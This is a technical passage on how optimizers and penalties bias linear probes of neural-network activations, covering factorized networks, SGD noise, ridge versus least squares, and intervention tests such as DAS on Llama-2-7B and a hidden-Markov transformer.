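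Real training takes finite steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a start of 0.0001, the first step multiplies the squared weights by 1.44 and 1.21, while gradient flow over the same time would multiply them by 1.49 and 1.22. By the end of training, the second weight is about 0.0195 instead of 0.0158. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that, for any depth and small enough steps, gradient descent still ends at a minimizer of the same kind of function, but with a shifted starting point in that function. The bound on the shift is proportional to the largest step size. They prove the same for gradients computed from random subsets of the data when the weights are nonnegative.

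In all of these results, the fitting procedure favours solutions that are sparse in particular coordinates. This bias is easier to justify for an attribution regression than for a probe on the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary.

### Products of matrices

A probe with several outputs has a weight matrix W. Instead of training W directly, the researcher can train the factors of a product W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁, which makes the probe a *deep linear network* of depth N. Splitting W into its *singular components* helps show what this changes. Each component takes the activation's position along one direction, multiplies it by a *singular value* σᵣ ≥ 0, and adds the result to the output along another direction. The *rank* of W is the number of nonzero singular values, and its *nuclear norm* is their sum.

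Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived how the singular values change under gradient flow:

dσᵣ/dt = N · σᵣ^(2 − 2/N) · gᵣ

Here gᵣ, the *pull*, is the rate at which the loss falls as σᵣ increases with its two directions held fixed. The equation requires the factors to start *balanced*, meaning that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for neighbouring factors. Small random initializations approximately satisfy this.

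At depth 1 the equation is dσᵣ/dt = gᵣ, so a singular value's current size does not affect its growth. At depth 2 it is dσᵣ/dt = 2σᵣgᵣ, the same proportional growth as for squared weights. Early in training, the error has hardly changed, so the pulls are nearly constant and σᵣ(t) = σᵣ(0) · e^(2gᵣt). Suppose two singular values start at 0.001 and have pulls of 1 and 0.5. At t = 3.45 they are 0.001 · e^6.9 ≈ 0.99 and 0.001 · e^3.45 ≈ 0.03. The table gives the same calculation for three depths, each at the time when the larger value reaches 0.99.

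| Depth N | Time t | Larger value | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

A single matrix ends up with two components in a ratio of 2 to 1, so a researcher would probably describe the property as two-dimensional. With the same pulls, the product of three matrices looks one-dimensional at the same point.

Arora and colleagues also worked out a case where the data consist of a single measurement of the matrix, so the pulls shrink but stay in proportion throughout training. With the starts and pulls above, when the larger value reached 100, the smaller would be about 50 at depth 1 and 0.32 at depth 2. At depth 3, the smaller value could never exceed 0.008, however large the other became.

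### Greedy rank growth, and why no norm describes it

Constant pulls describe only the start of training. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, solve a case where the data reveal the whole target matrix. At depth 2, each singular value then follows

dσᵣ/dt = 2σᵣ(μᵣ − σᵣ)

where μᵣ is its target. From a small start α, it stays near zero until a time of about log(1/α)/(2μᵣ) and then rises quickly to μᵣ. For targets of 1 and 0.5 and a start of 0.001, these times are 3.5 and 6.9. At t = 5 the two values are 0.96 and 0.11, and at t = 10 the smaller one has reached 0.49.

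The matrix therefore passes through a stage where it is nearly rank 1 and a later stage where it is rank 2. Li and colleagues show more generally that, under some assumptions, depth-2 gradient flow from an infinitesimally small start follows the same path as a greedy algorithm. The algorithm fits a rank-1 matrix until it stops improving. If the fit isn't yet optimal, the algorithm adds one tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, fits again at rank 2, and so on. For three or more factors, they prove the correspondence only for the early part of training, but it depends much less on an extremely small start.

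When the data are fully observed, only one matrix fits, so factorization changes how training reaches that matrix but affects the finished surrogate only if training stops early. When many matrices fit, training can end at the first rank that fits the data and never add the remaining components.

A norm would be a more convenient description than this one, as the L2 norm is for plain gradient descent. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that two factors started near zero give the exact solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result. Arora and colleagues extended that proof to every depth. If the nuclear norm were the full explanation, depth would therefore make no difference.

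Their experiments contradict this. Arora and colleagues trained products of two, three and four matrices to complete 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 from randomly chosen entries. With many entries, every depth recovered the true matrix, which also had the smallest nuclear norm. With few entries, the products had a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and the effect was stronger at depth 3 than at depth 2. They also ruled out the sum of the singular values raised to some power below one as an alternative, by constructing problems where gradient flow does not minimize it.

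Li and colleagues then found a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture. They also cite Razin and Cohen's class of matrix completion problems, in which gradient flow lowers the rank while every norm grows without limit. Therefore, no choice of penalty in a standard regression will reproduce the low-rank matrix that factorized training finds.

### Probes with one output

Most probes predict a single property, so their weight matrix has one row and only one singular value, which leaves no competition between components. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), gradient flow on a two-layer linear network with full matrices and infinitesimal initialization finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm, just as gradient descent on plain weights does from zero. For x = (2, 1) and y = 5, this gives the weights (2, 1), while elementwise factors give nearly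 (2.5, 0). Arora and colleagues mention that, for separable classes, gradient descent similarly converges to the maximum-margin direction at any depth under certain assumptions.

Adding a linear hidden layer to a single-output probe should therefore have little effect on the final probe if training starts from small weights and runs to convergence. The extra layer can still change how fast the probe trains, and therefore which direction it has learned if training stops after a few epochs.

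These are predictions from theory. Arora and colleagues experimented on synthetic matrices and film ratings. Unlike either, language-model activations have thousands of directions with very unequal variance. A researcher who uses a factorized probe can measure the effect of factorization directly by fitting the plain version to the same activations, then comparing the two directions by the angle between them and by the effects of changing activations along each.

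### Weight decay on the factors

Weight decay shrinks every trainable number a little at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a ridge penalty on those numbers. If the numbers are factors, however, the penalty on the resulting weights is no longer ridge. For a weight w = uv,

(λ/2)(u² + v²) = λ|w| + (λ/2)(|u| − |v|)²

The last term is zero when the two factors have equal magnitude, and the optimizer can reach that point without changing w. The smallest penalty for a given w is therefore λ|w|, which is the lasso penalty.

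For x = (2, 1), y = 5 and λ = 0.1, a ridge penalty on the plain weights gives about (1.96, 0.98). The same penalty on their factors gives (2.475, 0). Two researchers could therefore both report "weight decay 0.1" and reach opposite conclusions about whether the second input matters.

The same thing happens with matrices. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest total of squared entries that N factors need to produce W is N times the sum of σᵣ^(2/N). For two factors, this is twice the nuclear norm. For three or more, the exponent is below one, and the penalty favours low rank more strongly. Compare a matrix with singular values (1, 1) to one with singular values (2, 0):

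| Trainable form | Penalty for (1, 1) | Penalty for (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 2 | 4 |
| Two factors | 4 | 4 |
| Three factors | 6 | 4.76 |

Ridge on a single matrix favours the even spread, two factors give a tie, and three factors favour rank 1.

With three factors, weight decay can also remove components before they grow. Suppose the three factors of a component each have size u. Each factor grows at the rate gu² and decays at the rate λu, so it increases only if gu exceeds λ. A singular value that starts at 0.001 has u = 0.1, so with λ = 0.1 it grows only if the pull g is above 1. With two factors, a pull above 0.1 is enough, whatever the starting value. A component may therefore be missing from a three-factor probe because it started small.

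This explicit penalty is easy to confuse with the implicit bias because both produce sparse weights or low rank. But the implicit bias depends on the starting scale and disappears by the end of training if only one solution fits, while the penalty depends on λ and applies however much data there is. Refitting with zero weight decay shows how much of the sparsity came from the penalty, and repeating the original fit with a starting scale a hundred times larger shows how much came from the starting scale.

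A factorized surrogate trained with default software settings can have a penalty that the researcher did not intend. PyTorch's AdamW, a version of Adam with built-in weight decay, uses a decay of 0.01 unless the user changes it. The formulas above describe the effect of this decay only loosely, because AdamW shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step.

### Gradient noise acts like a smaller start

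*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which computes each step from a single example or a mini-batch, still reaches the minimum-norm solution when it trains plain weights from zero and an exact solution exists. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) showed that this is no longer true when each weight is a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

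Their result follows from the size of the steps. For an example with prediction error r, a step with learning rate η multiplies uᵢ by (1 − ηrxᵢ) and vᵢ by (1 + ηrxᵢ). It therefore multiplies uᵢvᵢ by

1 − η²r²xᵢ²

Under gradient flow, the product uᵢvᵢ stays equal to the starting size a throughout training. With finite steps it shrinks, and the final weights are close to those gradient flow would reach from a correspondingly smaller start. If each step changes the factors by 10%, the product shrinks by 1%. After 500 such steps it is 0.66% of its original value, so a start of 0.0001 acts like one of 0.00000066.

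Full-batch steps have this effect too, but it is usually weaker because the errors of different examples partly cancel in the average gradient. Single examples can cause large steps back and forth even when the average gradient is small. Pesme and colleagues modelled SGD as a continuous process whose noise has the same structure as SGD's. They proved that, with high probability and for small enough learning rates, this process converges to an exact solution. The effective starting point is smaller than the actual one by a factor that depends exponentially on the training loss summed over time, so slower convergence gives a sparser solution.

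They tested this on 40 observations with 100 inputs each, where only five inputs affected the target. SGD found solutions closer to the true weights than gradient descent did. When they computed the effective start from an SGD run and ran ordinary gradient descent from there, it converged towards the same point as SGD. This is good evidence for the mechanism as well as the outcome.

But larger steps do not always help. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) varied the learning rate on 20 observations of 30 inputs, three of which mattered. As the learning rate rose, the test error of SGD fell while that of full-batch gradient descent increased. Higher learning rates shrank the effective starts of both methods. SGD's noise shrank the starts of all coordinates about equally. The full-batch gradient was largest on the three inputs that mattered, so it shrank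 their starts most and held back the weights that should have grown. At small learning rates, both methods ended close to the gradient-flow solution. For random Gaussian inputs, the total shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a paper needs to report both.

Whether Adam or SGD generalizes better also depends on the factorization. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) reports that Adam generalized better than SGD in diagonal networks because of its bias towards sparsity, but worse in deep matrix factorization with noisy labels.

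### Where noise adds little

For products of full matrices, the effect of noise seems to be weaker. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trained such networks from small initial weights to reproduce a fixed target matrix. SGD learned the singular values in the same order as gradient descent, largest first, but took longer. The noise along each component peaked shortly before the network had fully learned it, then died away. In their analysis, SGD reaches the same final values as gradient flow when the labels have no noise.

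This is consistent with the result for diagonal networks. Corlouer and colleagues drew fresh data for every batch, so only the target matrix had zero error. Pesme and colleagues had fewer observations than weights, which left many exact solutions to select from. A probe trained on 2,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions is closer to the setting of Pesme and colleagues. The analysis by Corlouer and colleagues also assumes balanced factors whose singular directions already match the target's, although experiments without these assumptions showed the same order of learning.

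The wider evidence is mixed. Corlouer and colleagues cite Vyas and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh data at every step. Switching from high to low gradient noise during training led these networks to the same solution as low noise throughout. Corlouer and colleagues also cite Wang and Jacot, who found that SGD on deep linear networks with weight decay could jump from a higher rank to a lower one but not back.

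Label noise prevents SGD with a constant learning rate from settling. Let η be the learning rate, B the batch size, τ² the variance of the label noise and μ the target singular value. For small learning rates, Corlouer and colleagues find that a singular value in a network of depth N fluctuates around its target with a variance of about

(ηN/2B) · τ² · μ^(2 − 2/N)

With η = 0.01, B = 10, τ² = 0.1, μ = 1 and two factors, the standard deviation is 0.01. The average also moves above the target by a small amount proportional to the learning rate.

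In plain linear regression, this kind of noise mostly adds scatter to the fitted weights. Take a principal direction with variance s, and suppose the targets contain independent noise with variance τ². Each SGD step reduces the weight's distance from the least-squares value by a fraction ηs and adds a random amount with variance about η²sτ²/B. These effects balance when the weight's variance is about ητ²/(2B), which matches the formula above with N = 1. For the same settings, the standard deviation is 0.007. The weight is as likely to be too high as too low, so averaging over random seeds, or over the last part of training, removes most of the scatter.

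The variance s cancels, so the scatter eventually becomes as large in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones, although it takes on the order of 1/(ηs) steps to build up. Scatter in the low-variance directions has almost no effect on the loss, so two long runs with different seeds can have nearly the same error and still give measurably different probe directions, even when the least-squares solution is unique.

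## Fitting a regression probe and choosing its penalty

An exact least-squares solver is more prone than SGD to putting most of a probe's weight on directions along which the activations hardly vary. When this happens, changing the activations along the probe has almost no effect on the network's output. Emneby and colleagues explained the problem with a formula for the weight on each direction, and tested on two networks whether a ridge penalty prevents it.

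### How least squares inflates noise

Take the principal directions of the activations as coordinates, and subtract the mean from the activations and the targets. These coordinates are uncorrelated, so the fit splits into a separate small regression for each direction. If zⱼ is example j's coordinate along one direction and yⱼ is its target, the weight w on that direction minimizes

Σ(wzⱼ − yⱼ)² + λw²

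Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼyⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n turns the sums into the variance s along the direction and its covariance with the target:

w = covariance / (s + λ/n)

Now suppose that a direction has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample, its covariance with the target still differs from zero by chance. The typical size is the direction's standard deviation times the target's, divided by √n. Least squares (λ = 0) divides this by the variance, which is the square of the direction's deviation, so the typical weight is

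target deviation / (direction deviation × √n)

This grows without limit as the direction's deviation shrinks. With 8,000 examples and a target deviation of 1, a noise direction with deviation 0.01 gets a typical weight of 1.1. A direction that really carries the property, with deviation 2 and covariance 0.5, gets only 0.5/4 = 0.125. A penalty of 10,000 adds 1.25 to every variance and reverses the order:

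| Direction | Deviation | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the property | 2 | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| Noise | 1 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0009 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 11 | 0.000009 |

With the penalty, the typical noise weight is largest where the variance equals λ/n. It never exceeds 1/(2√λ), which is 0.005 here.

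Each inflated weight contributes little to the predictions. A weight of 1.1 on a deviation of 0.01 moves the prediction by about 0.01, while the direction that carries the property moves it by 0.25. A probe can therefore predict well even though its weight vector points almost entirely along noise. But the contributions of thousands of noise directions add up. Each direction explains about 1/n of the target's variance in n training examples, so 4,096 of them would explain about half the variance in 8,000 examples.

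The penalty can also be too large. Once λ/n is far above every variance, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target. Emneby and colleagues point out that the resulting probe does not point along the direction of greatest variance, because a high-variance direction unrelated to the target has no true covariance with it. In a finite sample, though, such a direction has some covariance with the target by chance, and this grows with the direction's standard deviation. The largest principal component in their Llama-2-7B data has a variance of 25,570, so its chance covariance with a target of standard deviation 1 would be about 1.8, which is larger than the useful direction's covariance of 0.5 in the table.

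None of this depends on where a network stores a property. The formula gives a reason to distrust least squares, but only an experiment on the network can show whether it uses the direction that ridge finds.

### Interchange interventions and DAS

In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and lets the network finish its computation. For a single direction v of length one, the base activation becomes

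a_base + (vᵀa_source − vᵀa_base)v

Suppose the base is a person born in the 1920s and the source is a person born in the 1980s. If v carries the year of birth, the network's answer should move to the 1980s.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why the direction matters with a network that outputs "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1. Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Transferring p from the source (p, q) = (1, 1) to the base (0, 1) should change the answer from "false" to "true". Copying h₁ gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The coordinate along the direction (0.94, 0.34) equals p, and copying that coordinate instead gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

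Geiger and colleagues' method, *Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS), finds such directions by gradient descent. It starts from one or more random directions, performs interchanges on many pairs of inputs, and compares each output with the one that the transferred property should produce. It then adjusts the directions to reduce the difference, keeping the network's weights fixed. On a task about whether two pairs of objects are alike, the best DAS fits changed the output as predicted in up to 100% of interchanges, compared with 73% for the best groups of individual neurons. These figures are the best of three random seeds, so they don't show how much the results vary with the seed.

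Emneby and colleagues used DAS as a reference. A probe is trained to predict the property and DAS to change the output, so agreement between them would be some evidence that the probe has found a direction the network uses.

### Two networks with known answers

The first network is a small transformer from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained it on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. Such a model moves randomly between unobserved states and emits a token at each move. An ideal predictor tracks a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The three probabilities sum to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal.

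Shai and colleagues recovered the fractal from 64-dimensional activations with ordinary linear regression. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, the error on the other 80% was similar, and when they shuffled the belief states, the fractal disappeared. These are good checks that the activations contain the belief state, but they don't test whether the network uses the fitted directions.

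Emneby and colleagues took the same trained network and listed all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens, weighting each by its probability, so the data contain no sampling noise. To test a probe, they made the smallest change to the activation that moves the probe's reading to a chosen belief state. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with the correct ones for that belief state. The mean squared difference is the *intervention loss*, and the probe's prediction error is the *probe loss*.

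For the second network, they used birth years in Llama-2-7B. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) had already shown that changing activations along some directions changes the years that language models state. In Llama-2-13B, one direction moved the stated birth year of Karl Popper from 1902 to as late as 1941, and another moved it to 2012. Heinzerling and Inui found these directions with partial least squares, which looks for directions that have high covariance with the target. Since usable directions exist, a probe that has no effect on the output has missed them.

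The prompts had the form "{name} was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. The output measure was the *expected decade*, the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. The researchers fitted probes to the layer-8 activation at the end of the name and tested them by interchange between people. The intervention loss was the mean squared difference between the expected decade and the source person's decade. For ridge regression, they tried about a dozen penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss.

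| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
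| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On both networks, least squares gives the lowest probe loss, but intervening along its directions has almost no effect on the output. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. The ridge directions have nearly as much effect as the DAS directions and lie much closer to them than the least-squares directions do. However, even ridge and DAS give only partial control over Llama-2-7B. The typical error, measured as the square root of the intervention loss, falls from 3.7 decades without an intervention to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS.

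The least-squares probe spreads its weight over many principal components, and components that have no effect individually could still have an effect together. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran DAS inside the space spanned by the components with the largest weights. They used seven components for the hidden Markov network, which hold over 99.9% of the squared weight, and 100 for Llama-2-7B, which hold 35%. DAS found no effective direction in either space. The evidence against a combined effect is stronger for the hidden Markov network than for Llama-2-7B, where the search left out most of the squared weight.

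### Held-out accuracy can favour the wrong probe

The usual way to catch a bad fit is to measure the error on held-out data. On the hidden Markov network, this test selects the probe that fails. In a separate experiment with a held-out split, the least-squares probe had an error of 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe, but it had no effect on the output. A held-out test penalizes only patterns that don't recur in new data, and a small covariance along a quiet direction can recur reliably even if no later computation depends on it.

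On Llama-2-7B, the held-out test does show that least squares overfits. Least squares fitted on 80% of the prompts had an error of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, compared with 0.27 and 0.28 for ridge. But this result may depend on the number of prompts. For normally distributed activations and targets with independent noise of variance τ², textbook theory predicts that least squares with p parameters, fitted on n prompts, has a training error of about τ²(1 − p/n) and a held-out error of about τ²n/(n − p). The training error of 0.067 on all 8,000 prompts implies τ² ≈ 0.14. For 6,400 prompts, the formulas then give 0.05 and 0.38, matching the observed errors. For 20,000 prompts, they give a held-out error of 0.17, well below the 0.28 for ridge fitted on 6,400.

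This calculation is an extrapolation, and Emneby and colleagues did not run the larger experiment. If it is right, then with more data, least squares would also outperform ridge on held-out data for Llama-2-7B. It also suggests that sampling noise is only part of the explanation. Of the 4,096 principal components, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, and pure noise would put about 4,085 in that range. But many components can together hold real information even if each one's covariance is too weak to detect, and the ridge probe apparently leaves some of that information out. Nobody has tested whether a least-squares probe fitted to far more prompts would affect the model's output.

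### "No penalty" means different things for different solvers

Emneby and colleagues computed their unpenalized probes exactly. Judging from the early-stopping formula derived earlier, gradient descent without a penalty would give very different probes on the same data, though this is not a result of their study.

On the hidden Markov network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the squared least-squares weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent from zero would need about 10¹⁹ steps to fit 63% of that weight, or some 300,000 years at a million steps per second. The probe's other components have an average variance of about 10⁻⁷, weighted by their share of the squared weight. At that variance, gradient descent would still need tens of millions of steps.

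The prediction would barely change, since the 10⁻¹⁸ direction supplies only about one ten-billionth of the variation in the probe's output. Variation that small may be rounding error. Layer normalization could cause this, because subtracting the mean of the 64 coordinates removes all real variation along one direction. Many least-squares routines discard directions below a numerical cutoff, so a different cutoff or number format could remove most of this probe's weight vector without visibly changing its accuracy.

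The largest variance on Llama-2-7B is 25,570, so gradient descent on half the mean squared error is stable only at learning rates below 2/25,570, or about 0.00008. At a rate of 0.00005, it takes 16,000 steps to reach t = 0.8, which corresponds to the study's best ridge penalty (1/t = λ/n = 1.25). It takes about a million steps to fit 63% of the weight along a direction with the variance of the least-squares probe, 0.021. A probe described as "a linear probe without regularization" could therefore be close to the best in the table or the worst, depending on whether the software iterates or solves exactly. Standardizing the coordinates first would change these numbers.

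### How far the ridge result extends

Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on the output, so the chosen probe's effect on the output is unsurprising. This is only a mild concern about the direction itself, because each of the dozen candidates was fitted to predict the property, and choosing among them can't create a new direction. But the result supports a narrower claim than "use ridge". The common practice is to choose the penalty by prediction error on left-out examples. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) did this when it predicted times and geographic coordinates from Llama-2's activations, and so did *World Properties without World Models* (2026), with a grid of penalties that ended at 1,000 for some fits and 100,000 for others. Emneby and colleagues don't report how well a penalty chosen this way works under intervention, but the held-out errors on the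 hidden Markov network suggest that it would be much too small there.

The agreement between ridge and DAS is harder to interpret, since it may arise partly because both favour high-variance directions. An interchange moves the activation by the difference between the source and base coordinates, which for random pairs is typically √(2s). On Llama-2-7B this is about 0.2 along the least-squares direction, 2.8 along the ridge direction and 4.1 along the DAS direction, so the least-squares direction would have the smallest effect even if the network were equally sensitive to all three. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains that such an edit works only if the direction differs between the two inputs and can influence the output. Because interchanges move the activation further along directions with more variance, DAS also receives stronger gradients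 along them.

Variance cannot be the whole explanation. The top principal component has about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, so it can account for at most 0.015% of the ridge probe's squared weight and at most 0.03% of the DAS direction's. The angle between the two directions is 26°, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be within a degree or so of perpendicular. DAS may still select high-variance directions among those that encode the year.

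Making every edit the same length would separate the network's sensitivity from the variance of the activations. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured sensitivity this way for 50 concepts in four language models. Directions computed as the difference between the mean activations of texts with and without a concept influenced the output 26% more than trained linear probes did. For a yes-or-no label, ridge regression approaches this same direction as the penalty grows, so the result is independent evidence for regularization. Its main weakness here is that the concepts are categories rather than numbers.

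DAS is also an imperfect standard. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared methods on 29 grammatical tasks and found that DAS had the largest effect on every model's output. But DAS could also make the models produce arbitrary words in place of the grammatical ones, so part of its advantage came from its access to the output during training. A later section covers misleading interventions.

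Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model, and they chose layer 8 because ridge probes worked best there. *CausalGym* offers some support from other models. On nine models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, linear discriminant analysis, which divides by the variance much as least squares does, barely outperformed random directions. Emneby and colleagues' theory covers only numerical targets, but most probes are classifiers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies the same family of penalties for two-class probes, which the next section covers.

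### Choosing the penalty

If the purpose is to claim that a network uses a direction, the penalty should come from an intervention test:

1. Divide the examples into separate sets for fitting, choosing the penalty and final testing. With birth years, no person should appear in more than one set.
2. Fit probes over a wide range of penalties. Since λ/n competes with the variances, a sensible grid runs from values of λ/n below the small variances to values near the largest. A penalty of 10,000 means little without the number of examples and the scale of the activations.
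3. Measure the intervention loss of each probe on the second set, along with the loss for no intervention and for random directions of similar variance. If the lowest loss falls at the end of the grid, extend the grid.
4. Report the probe loss and intervention loss of the chosen probe on the third set, and the angles between all probes that did about equally well. If those probes point in different directions, the intervention test has not determined the direction.

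Prediction error is enough for choosing the penalty of a probe that only has to detect a property. For probes used in steering, where researchers add the probe's direction to activations to change behaviour, the hidden Markov result is a reason to add an intervention test. *RAPTOR* (2026) tunes a ridge penalty for such probes but, according to Emneby and colleagues, selects it by validation accuracy.

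Shafran and Geva's *causal probes* can be used when a researcher can compute gradients through the network but has no known correct output to compare with. Their method finds the directions to which the output is most sensitive, averaged over many texts, and restricts the probe to 128 of them during training. This improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but lowered median classification accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. A single direction still has limits, because the direction that best promoted a concept varied greatly between texts.

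With only stored activations, no choice of penalty can show that the network uses a direction. Choosing the probe with the highest variance doesn't help, because variance rises with the penalty, so the rule would always pick the largest penalty. The researcher can still fit the probe on two separate halves of the data and discard components whose covariance with the property doesn't recur. This removes sampling noise but would not have caught the failure on the hidden Markov network. The researcher can also report how the direction changes across penalties, including the limit where the weights are proportional to the covariances. If an interpretation holds only for a narrow range of penalties, the data support only the claim that the property is decodable.

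## Fitting a direction that separates two classes

Most probes are used for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive. Researchers usually fit such a probe's direction in one of four ways, which can give very different directions from the same activations.

### Four methods

Let μ₁ be the mean activation of the training examples that have the concept and μ₀ the mean of those that don't. The simplest direction is the *difference of means*, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. It needs no optimizer or penalty, but it doesn't account for the spread within each class.

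The *Fisher discriminant* accounts for the spread. Let Σ_W be the *within-class covariance*, which describes how activations vary around their class mean. For a probe with weights w, the average scores of the two classes differ by wᵀΔμ, and the within-class variance of the scores is wᵀΣ_W w. The Fisher discriminant is the w that maximizes the squared difference divided by this variance, which is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ up to scale.

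*Penalized logistic regression* minimizes the logistic loss plus a ridge penalty. It has no closed formula, so a solver has to iterate.

A linear *support vector machine* (SVM) also has a ridge penalty, but it uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(wᵀa + b)). This loss is zero for every example that the probe classifies correctly with a score of absolute value at least 1. A popular implementation, scikit-learn's SGDClassifier, trains on one example at a time in random order and stops when the loss no longer improves. The direction it finds therefore depends on the seed and the stopping rule as well as the penalty.

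### From the Fisher discriminant to the difference of means

With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ_W has no inverse and the Fisher formula breaks down. The usual remedy is to penalize the length of w as well. The probe then minimizes

½wᵀΣ_W w + (λ/2)‖w‖² − wᵀΔμ

which trades the gap between the classes against the variance within them and the length of the weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives (Σ_W + λI)w = Δμ, where I is the identity matrix, so

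w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

As λ approaches zero, w approaches the Fisher discriminant if Σ_W is invertible. When λ is much larger than every variance, Σ_W has little effect, so w is approximately Δμ/λ, which points along the difference of means.

Ridge regression on the labels gives the same directions. It uses the total covariance, which is Σ_W plus a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying that extra term by w gives a multiple of Δμ, so the ridge solution is w with a different length. The λ here corresponds to λ/n in the birth-year regressions.

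In an example with two coordinates, the class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The formula gives weights proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9). The table shows how well each direction separates the classes when they are normally distributed. The measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (one with the concept) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

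| λ | Weights, scaled so the first is 1 | AUROC | Cosine with Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.82) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The second coordinate alone contains no information about the class. But it measures the noise in the first coordinate well, so the Fisher discriminant subtracts it and separates the classes much better than the first coordinate does alone.

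Logistic regression and SVMs reach the same direction at one end and a different one at the other. This table assumes an unpenalized intercept and fewer examples than dimensions:

| Method | Very large penalty | Very small penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Regularized discriminant | Δμ | The part of Δμ along which neither class varies |
| Logistic regression | Δμ | Maximum margin |
| SVM | Δμ, if the classes are equally large | Maximum margin |

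### Filters and patterns

Reading the Fisher weights (1, −0.90) as importance would wrongly suggest that the second coordinate carries the concept almost as strongly as the first. Researchers have made the same mistake with classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains the mistake by distinguishing a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a *pattern*, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A brain-computer interface needs a good filter to read the patient's intention accurately, but a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs the pattern.

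To turn a filter into a pattern, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the total covariance of the data and divide by the variance of the filter's output. Each entry of the pattern is, up to scale, the covariance between one coordinate and the output. With equally large classes, the total covariance in the example has diagonal entries 1.25 and 1, and 0.9 off the diagonal. Multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0), and dividing by the output variance of 0.44 gives (1, 0), the difference of means. For the Fisher discriminant, this conversion always recovers the direction of Δμ.

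A penalty breaks this correspondence. At λ = 1, the filter is (1, −0.45), and the same calculation gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0.53), which wrongly suggests that the second coordinate carries the concept. This happens because the filter's output still contains noise that correlates with the second coordinate. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the magnitudes of its patterns, partly because regularization can affect their signs. A researcher who has labels can avoid the problem by computing the difference of means directly.

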